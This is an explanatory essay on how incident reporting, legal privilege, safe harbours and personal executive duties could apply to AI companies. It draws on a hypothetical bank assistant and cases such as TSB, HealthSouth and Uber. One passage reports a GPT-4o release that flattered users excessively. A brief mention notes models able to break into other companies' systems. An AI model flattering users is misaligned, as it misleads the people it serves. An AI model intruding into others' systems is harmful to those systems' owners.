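*Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?* (Howell, Burns and colleagues, 2015) compared English hospitals' reporting rates with their staff's survey answers. Rates were slightly higher where staff said that managers kept reports confidential (a correlation of 0.17) and slightly lower where staff said that managers punished people (-0.18). Each correlation accounts for only about 3 percent of the variation in hospitals' rankings. Reporting rates were even more weakly correlated with whether staff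 felt that managers treated them fairly, and that correlation was not statistically significant. The correlation with telling staff what had changed because of their reports was 0.20, so feedback may matter about as much as confidentiality. These correlations don't establish causation, but an AI company could give its engineers that kind of feedback without waiting for a new law.

### What lawyers do to written findings

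Research on cyberattacks is more relevant to AI companies, which face similar incidents and hire similar lawyers. American courts generally cannot make a company disclose what it tells its lawyers in confidence to get legal advice. They also protect many documents that the company or its representatives prepare because they expect a lawsuit. If a law firm hires the technical investigators, their findings may qualify for both protections, so companies often call a lawyer first after a breach and let the lawyer run the inquiry.

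For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed 69 lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others between 2020 and 2022. None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half routinely told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers requested a formal report in fewer than 5 percent of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

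The threat of disclosure seems to have made this worse. In 2020, a court ordered the bank Capital One to give plaintiffs an investigator's report on a data breach. One lawyer told the researchers that about 75 percent of the lawyer's cases had produced written reports before that ruling, and that at least 75 percent now did not. When lawyers do allow a report, they often edit it heavily. One asked investigators for "no adjectives, no adverbs". Recommendations also create legal risk. If a report lists nine repairs and the company makes only three before suffering another attack, the list becomes evidence of negligence.

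Lawyers were more willing to commission a report when the company had behaved well, so the written record leaves out many of the worst failures. Some lawyers thought spoken advice was enough. Investigators replied that staff leave, that lawyers garble technical advice when they pass it on, and that a head of security has trouble getting a bigger budget without something in writing.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews cannot establish how common these practices are. They also suspect that some law firms exaggerate the danger, since few breaches lead to lawsuits and the firms earn money by running the inquiries. An AI company that has broken into someone else's systems has more reason to expect a lawsuit than one that was breached, so its lawyers would probably be at least as cautious.

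OpenAI's report on the July 2026 incident does not say who decided to resume testing. A lawyer trying to limit the company's liability would have wanted that left out, but there is no public evidence that lawyers shaped the report.

Regulators can overcome some of this caution if companies depend on them. A state insurance regulator told the researchers that it usually got the information it wanted because it could revoke an insurer's licence. No AI regulator in the United States has that kind of power over developers.

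### Just culture

Just culture is an approach to discipline that tries to make people feel safe admitting mistakes without excusing everything they do. GAIN Working Group E distinguishes four kinds of conduct:

- Human error: the person did something they did not mean to do.
- Negligence: the person failed to see a risk that they should have seen.
- Recklessness: the person saw a serious risk and took it without good reason.
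- Intentional violation: the person knew what would result and went ahead.

Under a just culture, the company does not punish someone who was unaware of the risk, even if they should have known, but it does punish recklessness. The outcome should not affect whether the company punishes someone. When the head of lending waived the retest, they took the same risk whether or not a customer later lost money.

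The bank can start by asking whether the head of lending knowingly broke a safety rule, and whether the rule was workable. If a retest took six weeks and the bank had allowed one week before the launch, whoever set the schedule is largely at fault. If the retest took an afternoon, waiving it looks reckless.

A further check is the substitution test, in which reviewers consider whether a person with similar training would have done the same in that situation. If every manager at the bank waives retests before a launch, the head of lending passes. Punishing one manager for what everyone does would be unfair, but the test could excuse almost any shortcut in an industry where every company is in a hurry. It works best if reviewers look for the source of the habit, which may be a bonus that depends on launching on time.

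The bank would probably coach the engineer for softening her summary rather than punish her. That makes it easier for her to be candid with the bank, but courts don't have to follow its disciplinary policy. Negligence can be enough for a customer to win damages even if the bank forgives it, so the bank's lawyer would still tell her to phone.

### Separating the report from the facts

One answer is to give the report to a body that cannot punish anyone, as US aviation does with NASA. The engineer would tell this body about the waiver, and it would warn other banks to check whether their managers skip retests. The banking regulator would have to discover the waiver for itself. This division is reasonable if the bank keeps a good audit trail, because an inspector could then find the head of lending's signature without the engineer's help. But if the assistant were still giving bad advice, the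 body receiving the report would need permission to alert someone who could stop it.

Denmark's experience suggests that the separate systems Wei and Heim propose are not always necessary. Danish reports went to the aviation regulator, and people still filed them, perhaps because the law strictly limited how the regulator could use them.

Another design protects the report but not the underlying facts. A 2022 US law on cyber incidents at critical infrastructure keeps a company's report to the government out of court, along with any document created solely to prepare it. Other records remain available. Under a similar rule for AI, the customer's lawyer could not obtain the engineer's report, but could demand the 3 March test results and the 5 March waiver, and could question the engineer under oath.

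This works only if those other records exist. If the bank kept no trail, the protected report might be the only record that the head of lending waived the test. The company might also try to shield ordinary test results by labelling them as preparation for a report. A law that protects reports should therefore require companies to keep the basic records separately.

Schwarcz and colleagues propose something close to this for cyberattacks. They would protect everything a company writes while responding to a breach, whether or not a lawyer is involved, and let it share those documents with insurers and regulators without losing the protection. The company would also have to publish a standard set of facts that anyone could use against it. Plaintiffs could still obtain documents from before the breach, including the waiver in the bank's case.

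### Safe harbour for AI companies

A safe harbour goes further by reducing the penalty for the failure itself. It can lapse if the company reports late or lies. Suppose the bank learns of the bad advice on 20 March and has 72 hours to report. If it reports the waiver by 23 March, the regulator cancels the fine but still makes the bank compensate customers. If it reports in April, or claims that the assistant passed its retest, it must also pay the full fine.

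A company that misses a strict deadline by a day has less reason to report at all. Reducing the protection from punishment gradually after the deadline would help. The rule should also let companies correct honest mistakes, since anyone who reports within 72 hours will get some things wrong.

Supporters argue that a government needs early warnings more than it needs the money from fines. GovAI wants governments to pilot safe harbours for this reason. The earlier calculation about silence shows how large the discount would have to be. If the company pays only a fraction a of L (the cost of admitting an incident) when it reports, and p and C are again the chance of exposure and the extra cost of having hidden the incident, silence is cheaper when:

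aL > p(L + C), which is the same as L > pC / (a - p) if a is greater than p

If the chance of exposure is 20 percent and the extra cost is $5 million, as before, halving the cost of admission raises the threshold from $1.25 million to about $3.3 million. Making reporting cheaper for every incident, however bad, would take a cut of at least 80 percent, which is close to immunity.

Opponents say that such a discount rewards the companies best able to prevent the harm. An air traffic controller who misjudges a distance usually couldn't have hired a second controller, but an AI company decides how much to spend on testing and when to launch. Suppose a precaution costs $700,000 and would save the company $1 million in expected penalties and claims. If the company expects to report and have half of those costs forgiven, the precaution would save only $500,000, so the company might skip it.

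The opponents have the stronger case on compensation, because victims would lose money through a deal between the company and the state. Their case is weaker on fines, but waiving California's maximum fine of $1 million would hardly influence a large developer that fears lawsuits and lost customers. Leniency is safest for employees. Protecting the engineer from dismissal and prosecution, unless she had been reckless herself, would encourage candour without reducing what the bank owes anyone.

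### What the laws and bills provide

The laws on AI incidents offer companies some secrecy but little protection in court. California exempts incident reports from public records requests, but a plaintiff who sues a developer could still ask the developer for a copy, and the exemption does not make the report inadmissible as evidence.

The EU's AI Act requires authorities to keep the information they receive, including trade secrets, confidential. But for general-purpose models, the AI Office both receives the reports and investigates breaches. The Commission says that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, so a company that files one can still deny that it broke the law, but the facts in the report can be used against it.

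New EU product liability rules will add to the pressure. They cover software and apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. If someone makes a plausible claim for injury or property damage, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court will presume that the product was defective. A patient harmed by the hospital's note-drafting assistant might benefit, but the bank's customer would not, because the rules do not cover purely financial losses.

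In the United States, the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA cannot prevent a report from being used in court. The 2022 law on critical infrastructure can, but only for reports of the cyber incidents it covers. Schwarcz and colleagues add that the law does nothing to make companies investigate thoroughly or write down what they find.

The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, would shield AI developers from some lawsuits when professionals such as doctors use their products, provided the developers publish documentation of how their models work and where they fail. A developer would lose this protection if it acted recklessly, or if it failed to update the documentation within 30 days of discovering an important new kind of failure. These requirements could help the hospital learn about faults in its assistant. The protection would not cover the bank's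 assistant, which advises customers directly, or an internal test like OpenAI's.

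## Whether personal duties change what executives decide

Many people who would protect the bank's engineer when she admits to softening her summary want the law to be stricter with the head of lending, who read her warning and waived the retest. They would give the executive who decides personal legal duties, on top of the company's existing ones.

The argument for personal duties is that they make executives personally liable for their decisions. When a regulator fines a bank, the shareholders bear the cost, often years later, and the executive behind the decision may have left with the bonus. A company that expects to earn more from an early launch than it would lose in fines can treat the fines as a business expense. But an executive who is banned from the industry or convicted of a crime can't pass that penalty on to shareholders or customers.

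Suppose that launching on time without a retest would earn the bank an extra $20 million and has a 5 percent chance of leading to a $50 million fine. The fine costs the bank $2.5 million on average, so the launch looks like good business. The head of lending would get a $500,000 bonus for it, and a ban would cost them $15 million in future earnings. If p is the chance of a breach, s is the share of breaches for which the regulator bans the person responsible, V is what the ban costs them and B is the bonus, the head of lending does better by holding back when:

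psV > B

With these figures, the regulator would have to ban the responsible person after more than two thirds of breaches for the average loss to exceed the bonus. If it did so after one in ten, the average loss would be $75,000, far less than the bonus. Real executives may fear a ban far more than they would fear an average loss of this size, but a duty that regulators seldom enforce gives them less reason to decide differently.

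### The UK's Senior Managers Regime

Britain has tried personal duties on a large scale in finance. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025) traces the rules to the financial crisis of 2007–08 and the LIBOR scandal of 2012, in which banks had manipulated a benchmark interest rate. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards proposed the rules in the same 2013 report that criticised the three lines of defence. The rules took effect for banks in 2016 and later for insurers and most other financial firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which is part of the Bank of England, run the regime.

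A firm must get a regulator's approval before it appoints anyone to certain senior roles, such as chief executive or chief risk officer. The regulator considers whether the candidate is "fit and proper" for the job. In the 2024–25 financial year, the PRA approved 1,130 applications and the FCA 5,264.

Each senior manager also has a written statement of responsibilities. If the bank with the mortgage assistant were British, one of these statements would assign mortgage advice to a particular person, probably the head of lending. That person would answer for the advice whether a human or software gave it, and could not claim that everyone thought the technology department was in charge.

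The main duty is to take reasonable steps to prevent the firm from breaking the rules. To punish a manager for failing in it, the regulator has to show four things:

- The person was a senior manager at the time.
- The firm broke a regulatory requirement.
- The manager was responsible for the activity in which the breach occurred.
- The manager did not take the steps that someone in their position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid it.

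Under legislation Parliament passed in 2013, a senior manager at a bank that broke the rules would have been guilty of misconduct unless they could show that they had taken reasonable steps. The government came to think this unfair, and a 2016 law moved the burden of proof to the regulator. The change makes records more important, because a regulator without evidence of what the manager knew and did will probably lose its case.

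The regulators can fine managers, censure them publicly or ban them. FCA rules forbid firms from paying an employee's fine or insuring anyone against one, although insurance can cover the legal costs. A senior manager whose decision causes a bank to fail can also be convicted of a criminal offence and imprisoned for up to seven years if their conduct fell far below what anyone could reasonably expect.

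Firms must also certify every year that employees below this level who could do significant harm are fit for their jobs, and basic conduct rules apply to most staff. In June 2025, about 139,000 people held certificates, covering about 262,000 functions.

### What the first ten years show

The completed case closest to AI concerns a failed computer migration. In April 2018, the British bank TSB moved its customer records to a new system, and many customers could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The regulators fined TSB £48.65 million in 2022. In 2023, the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620. It found that he had not taken reasonable steps to make sure that TSB supervised the supplier running the project or had enough assurance that the supplier was ready.

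A senior manager can therefore be personally responsible for technology that another company runs. But the manager's fine was about 1/600 of the bank's and came five years after the failure, so an executive who stands to earn a bonus from a launch might accept the risk of a similar penalty.

The best-known cases are about personal conduct more than oversight. In 2018, the two regulators fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify the author of an anonymous letter. Staley kept his job. In 2023, the FCA decided to ban him from senior roles for misleading it about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and a tribunal upheld the ban in 2025. These cases show that the regulators will act against a powerful executive, but not what happens to one who launches a product after reading a warning about it.

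A small number of cases could mean that the regime works, because managers who fear punishment behave better, or that regulators can rarely prove what a manager should have done. It is impossible to tell which from the number alone. In the PRA's 2020 evaluation of the regime, about 95 percent of the firms it surveyed said the regime was improving individual behaviour. However, firms have an obvious reason to give their regulator that answer, and the survey had no comparison group of firms without the regime.

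HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime Consultation Response* (2026) concludes that, after ten years, several of the regime's legal requirements had produced paperwork without further improving governance or conduct. Some of the 58 respondents wrote that the annual certificate had become a formality. Firms with many certified staff carried out thousands of assessments a year, which they thought added little. A minority of respondents said that certification strengthens individual accountability below the top level and that some firms would relax their standards without it.

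The government and the regulators want to cut the regime's burden by half. A bill introduced in the House of Lords on 19 May 2026 would remove certification from the statute and let firms fill some senior roles by notifying the regulator instead of seeking approval. It would also repeal the statutory requirement for statements of responsibilities and let the regulators decide when firms need them. *SMCR+ View* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reported in July that the bill had reached its committee stage and might become law by the end of the year. Much of the bill's effect will depend on rules the regulators have yet to write.

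None of these changes would remove the duty to take reasonable steps. For AI, the planned repeal of the rules on statements matters most, because a regulator would find it much harder to establish who was responsible for an assistant's advice without a document, written before the harm, that names the person.

### Sarbanes-Oxley and the signature

The US Congress chose a different method in 2002, after the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom collapsed amid accounting fraud. Its Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a public company to sign a certificate with every annual and quarterly report, stating that they have read the report, that to their knowledge it contains no material falsehood, and that the accounts fairly present the company's position.

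The two officers also certify that they are responsible for the company's controls, have evaluated them recently, and have told the auditors about any serious weaknesses and any fraud involving management. They must have designed the controls so that people within the company bring them material information, which means an officer who arranges not to hear bad news can't truthfully sign.

An officer who certifies a report knowing that it does not meet the requirements faces up to 10 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million. If the false certification was also wilful, the limits are 20 years and $5 million. The prosecutor must prove what the officer knew. A separate provision requires both officers to repay certain bonuses and profits from share sales if misconduct leads the company to restate its accounts, and courts have applied it to officers who took no part in the misconduct.

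Few chief executives can check thousands of transactions personally, so most large companies have a chain of sub-certification. A regional finance manager certifies the region's figures to a divisional head, who certifies the division's to the chief financial officer. The Act doesn't require this chain, which spread because top executives wanted some assurance before they signed.

The first big trial showed how hard it is to prove that an executive knew about a fraud. Prosecutors charged Richard Scrushy, the former chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, over a fraud of about $2.7 billion. All five of its former chief financial officers pleaded guilty, and several testified that Scrushy knew. Scrushy had signed off on the figures but denied knowing about the fraud, and a jury acquitted him on every count in 2005. The executives who had handled the figures went to prison or received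 lighter sentences.

### Studies of certification and liability

Investors' reactions to the first certificates were mixed. Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2007), in *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, found that the certificates required of large companies in the summer of 2002 had no detectable effect on share prices. Hirtle (2006) studied only bank holding companies and found that their shares rose when executives certified. Banks' accounts are particularly hard for outsiders to check, which might explain the difference.

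Executives changed their behaviour after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, though partly in ways Congress did not intend. In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) compared two ways of making a company's profits look better. Adjusting accounting estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay, had been increasing before the Act and fell afterwards. Changing real business decisions, for example by cutting research to meet a quarterly target, increased after the Act. Executives apparently switched from the first method, which could make their certificates false, to the second, which did not.

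Requiring a chief executive to certify particular safety tests could have a similar effect at AI developers. Staff might train the model specifically to pass those tests, much as Power's account of auditing would predict.

*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than a hundred studies and found signs that financial reporting had improved. It also explained that nobody can be sure the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was responsible, because the Act applied to nearly all public companies at once, leaving no good comparison group, and other reforms began at about the same time.

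A much older natural experiment gives better evidence of cause and effect. In nineteenth-century New England, a bank manager could lose personal wealth if the bank failed. New laws protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only in marriages that took place after the laws changed. Two managers in the same town could therefore have different amounts to lose because one married a few years later. *For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) compares the banks run by managers who married before and after the change. Banks whose managers married after it, and so had more protection, borrowed more relative to their capital and lost more in the depression of the 1870s.

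This is good evidence that personal exposure changes what executives decide. But those managers stood to lose money almost automatically when the bank failed, without a regulator having to prove that anyone had acted unreasonably. Investigators and tribunals have to enforce a modern duty, and the UK's record suggests that they punish few people for poor oversight.

### The UK regime meets AI

British regulators have decided that the existing regime should cover AI. In 2022, they asked whether to require firms to give a senior manager specific responsibility for AI, and most respondents opposed this. In a 2024 update, the FCA explained how its current rules apply to AI, and its guidance still lists senior managers' accountability among the rules relevant to using AI safely.

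At the bank, the head of lending therefore answers for the mortgage assistant as part of answering for mortgages. This is sensible because the head of lending controls the launch date and the sales targets. A separate AI officer might understand the model better but have no power over either, and the head of lending could then treat the assistant's mistakes as somebody else's problem.

The existing rules don't specify what a manager must do about an AI model. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee recommended that the FCA publish comprehensive, practical guidance by the end of the year, including on how the Senior Managers Regime applies to AI. In July, the FCA published *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a wider study of AI in consumer finance. According to Simmons & Simmons, nobody who responded to the review argued for a different approach to accountability. The review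 found that the regime restrains firms that would otherwise pursue growth regardless of the consequences and treat regulatory penalties as a "priced risk".

Slaughter and May's *What the Mills Review says about AI in financial services* quotes the Review's conclusion that the overall framework "remains sound". Regulation Tomorrow's *FCA publishes Mills Review into AI* (2026) adds that the regime works best where AI helps a person to decide, and that responsibility becomes harder to identify as systems grow more autonomous and opaque. When an AI system acts within set limits while people monitor it, everyone may know which manager is accountable, but that manager will struggle to show that they had meaningful control.

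The review called for more guidance on reasonable steps but didn't provide it. In its analysis, *The Mills Review*, CMS, another law firm, doesn't expect the coming reforms of the regime to provide that guidance either. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment managers, asked for definitions of "reasonable steps" and "meaningful oversight", as Brusnahan reported in *CFA Institute calls for greater clarity from FCA's AI approach*.

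The FCA published its guidance on 19 October, meeting the committee's deadline. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026) gives examples of good and poor practice drawn from its supervision and from firms' trials. LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), which reposts a note by the law firm Latham & Watkins, lists the guidance's three main subjects as consumer protection, governance and accountability, and firms' ability to withstand disruption. Lawyers disagreed about how much the guidance had clarified. David Rundle, a partner at the law firm BCLP, thought it did little to explain what the regulator expects, according to Investment Week's *BCLP lawyer David Rundle* (2026).

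A month later, the regulator published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. According to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026), the regulator reminded firms that their obligations stay with the business and its senior managers when they use AI agents. The company that supplies the bank's model has no approved senior managers unless it is also a regulated financial firm.

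Enforcement may settle some of these questions. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reported that lawyers expected action after the regulator found failings in the use of AI at more than 200 firms. Managers would then learn what counts as reasonable steps from the first few cases in which people were punished for not taking them.

### Reasonable steps for a model that changes weekly

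The test depends on what a competent manager in the same role would have done at the time. Ordinary lending processes have decades of practice to compare with. A manager reads the monthly figures, asks about anything odd, sends someone to check a sample of files and follows up. The process is much the same in March as in February, so February's check is still useful.

Suppose the supplier of the bank's model updates it every week. The head of lending approves version 7 after a careful review, but by the following Friday customers are using version 8. The new version may behave differently in ways nobody intended, and the supplier may not have described every change, so the review is only partial evidence of how version 8 behaves.

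Testing each version helps, but showing that unsuitable advice is rare takes many test conversations. If 1,000 test conversations produce no unsuitable advice, the bank can be about 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 3 in 1,000, because 0.997^1000 is roughly 0.05. At the assistant's pace of 1,000 conversations every 40 minutes, that could still mean more than 100 unsuitable recommendations a day. Equal confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 would require about 30,000 test conversations with no unsuitable advice, and the bank would have to repeat the test after the next update. Someone has to decide which rate is acceptable, and reasonable managers could choose rates that differ by a factor of ten.

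Managers also can't inspect a model's reasoning the way they can read a loan officer's file. HCR Law's *FCA's AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) records the objection that it is unduly burdensome to hold managers responsible for systems they don't fully understand. The FCA considers it reasonable to expect a certain level of understanding. The regulator has a point, since the bank chose to use the assistant, and a manager who can't understand a product well enough to control it can decline to launch it.

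A regulator could clarify the duty without knowing how the model works, by tying the required steps to changes in the product. For the bank, reasonable steps might be to refuse any update that arrives without notice, repeat a test of a fixed size before each release, keep the previous version ready, and use an automatic stop like the one in its escalation rule. A manager who had taken all these steps could defend the decision even if version 8 then failed, while one who had skipped a step would have to explain why. The list would need regular revision, and some firms would do only what was on it, but managers would at least have something to follow before the first prosecution.

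### What could transfer to AI developers

The UK regime would be hard to copy for companies such as OpenAI. It depends on a regulator that can refuse to approve a chief executive and can withdraw a firm's permission to do business, and no US agency has those powers over AI developers. The regime also punishes a manager only if the firm has broken a rule. Banks are subject to thousands of pages of rules, but a frontier developer in California is subject to few, and the most important is to follow a safety framework that it wrote itself and can keep vague.

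Certification would be simpler. A chief executive could certify every quarter that the company had followed its published framework, had reported every incident it was required to report, and had a system that brought serious findings to the person signing. To certify the last point in the summer of 2026, OpenAI's chief executive would have had to ask whether an alert like the one on 27 June would reach the company's leaders. An executive who learned before signing that such alerts didn't reach them would have had a strong personal reason to fix the problem.

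Some executives outside accounting must also certify compliance personally. In 2019, the US Federal Trade Commission fined Facebook $5 billion over its handling of users' data and required Mark Zuckerberg to certify each quarter that the company was complying with a new privacy programme. Zuckerberg could personally face civil or criminal penalties for a false certification. New York's Department of Financial Services, which also houses the state's new AI office, has a similar rule for cybersecurity. Each April, a financial company's highest-ranking executive and its head of security must sign either a certification that the company materially complied with the rules in the previous year or an acknowledgement that it did not, which identifies the failures and gives a timetable for repairs. The acknowledgement gives an honest executive an alternative to signing something false or refusing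 to sign.

California came close to requiring this for AI. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have made developers of the largest models put senior staff in charge of compliance. The chief technology officer, or someone more senior, would also have had to sign an annual statement of compliance. An earlier version would have treated false statements as perjury, but the bill's sponsor dropped the criminal penalty a month before the veto, after objections from the industry. SB 53, which replaced the bill a year later, forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but places its penalties on the company. The SAFE AI Act draft in the current congressional debate would place liability on developers, so shareholders would again pay.

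Directors already have some personal duties under the law of Delaware, where OpenAI's operating company, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet are all incorporated. Since the Caremark case of 1996, Delaware courts have held that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee the company. They can be liable if they utterly failed to set up any system for reporting risks to the board, or if they had such a system and consciously ignored its reports.

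For years, courts dismissed almost every claim of this kind at the first hearing. That began to change in 2019 with a case about Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had infected people with listeria and killed three. Managers had received positive tests for the bacteria, but the board had no food safety committee and did not require managers to report such problems to it. Delaware's Supreme Court let the shareholders sue because food safety was essential to a company that made only food. In 2021, a lower court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors after two crashes of its 737 MAX. In 2023, another decision extended the duty to officers such as department heads, who must watch for warning signs in their own areas and report them upwards.

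Safety is essential to a company that builds models able to break into other companies' systems, so these cases give AI boards a reason to create a committee and insist on regular reports. They have much less effect on particular decisions. OpenAI's board has a safety committee, which would probably defeat a claim that it had no system. On the other ground, shareholders would have to show that directors knew of a danger and chose to ignore it, so a director who was never told of the danger would not be liable.

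Any damages go to the company, not to the people it harmed. Boeing's directors settled for $237.5 million, and their insurers paid. OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh the public's interests alongside the shareholders'. Only shareholders can sue to enforce that duty.

### Warnings that leaders declined

Personal duties matter most when someone with authority receives a warning and decides not to act on it. Few such cases in AI are public, and the evidence varies.

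In February 2026, an 18-year-old carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI's automated review had flagged the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025 for descriptions of gun violence. About a dozen employees discussed it and some urged the company's leaders to contact the Canadian police, but the leaders decided not to. OpenAI confirmed that it had banned the account and considered a referral, but said it had not seen the credible and imminent risk of serious harm that its rules then required. It later told the Canadian government that it would refer the same account under its revised rules.

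These accounts establish that staff raised the possibility of a referral and that the company declined, but not which leaders took part, what they had read, or whether a call to the police would have prevented the attack. OpenAI had a rule and applied it, so an inquiry into reasonable steps would have to ask whether the rule was reasonable and whether anyone senior had approved it knowing what it would exclude.

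The second case harmed fewer people, but it is better documented because OpenAI published an account of it. Before the company released an overly flattering version of GPT-4o in April 2025, some of its expert testers reported that the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the formal tests and a trial with users looked good. A week later, the company wrote that this had been "the wrong call", but did not name the person who made it.

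On 13 March 2018, Uber manager Robbie Miller emailed executives to warn that the company's self-driving cars were often damaged in accidents and that their operators needed better supervision. According to *The Information*, he recommended a much smaller fleet and a second person in each car. Five days later, one of the cars killed the woman in Tempe. Executives had little time to reorganise the test programme, but they could have suspended it. It isn't clear that anyone had formally rejected Miller's advice. An escalation rule with a deadline would have required someone to accept or reject it.

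### Scapegoats, defensive decisions and duties without power

The most serious objection to personal duties is that they tend to fall on the wrong person, and the Tempe case illustrates this. In 2019, a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. Prosecutors charged the operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser offence and received three years' probation. The NTSB had also criticised the company, but the courts punished only the operator, who was at the bottom of the hierarchy.

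The UK regime partly addresses this problem because the statement of responsibilities exists before anything goes wrong, so a company can't choose its culprit afterwards. A firm can still give a difficult area to a junior executive or to someone about to retire, which is one argument for keeping the regulator's approval for the most important roles. Sub-certification creates the same danger at lower levels. If the bank's engineer has to sign that the assistant is safe before the head of lending signs, the head of lending can use that signature as a defence, and the engineer takes on a liability. A law on certification could prevent this by making the senior officer answerable regardless of what anyone below has signed.

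People who fear punishment also protect themselves with paperwork. The head of lending might commission three consultants' reports and keep every email without benefiting customers. Abarca's case suggests regulators can look beyond the paperwork, since the PRA asked whether TSB had really tested its supplier's readiness. But that investigation took years, and a regulator short of staff will be tempted to count the documents instead.

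Fear of punishment can also distort the decision itself. Suppose OpenAI's systems flag 1,000 accounts a month for violent writing, and one belongs to a person who will attack someone. An executive who faces prison for missing that account, but no penalty for referring the other 999, will send all 1,000 to the police. Officers would then question hundreds of novelists and unhappy teenagers, and might have less time for the future attacker. Executives should therefore have a duty to follow a sound decision process, with penalties for needless referrals as well as for recklessly failing to report. Punishing honest misjudgements could also make staff less willing to report incidents, as the Dutch prosecution of air traffic controllers seems to have done.

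Executives may also be responsible for things they don't know about or can't control. The Sarbanes-Oxley rule on controls deals with ignorance reasonably well by making the officer responsible for creating a way to find out. Lack of power needs a different remedy, which is to place the duty on whoever has the authority to decide. A chief safety officer who can advise against a launch but can't stop it should not have to answer for it. If the chief executive makes that decision, whether at OpenAI, Anthropic or the bank, the chief executive should have to sign.
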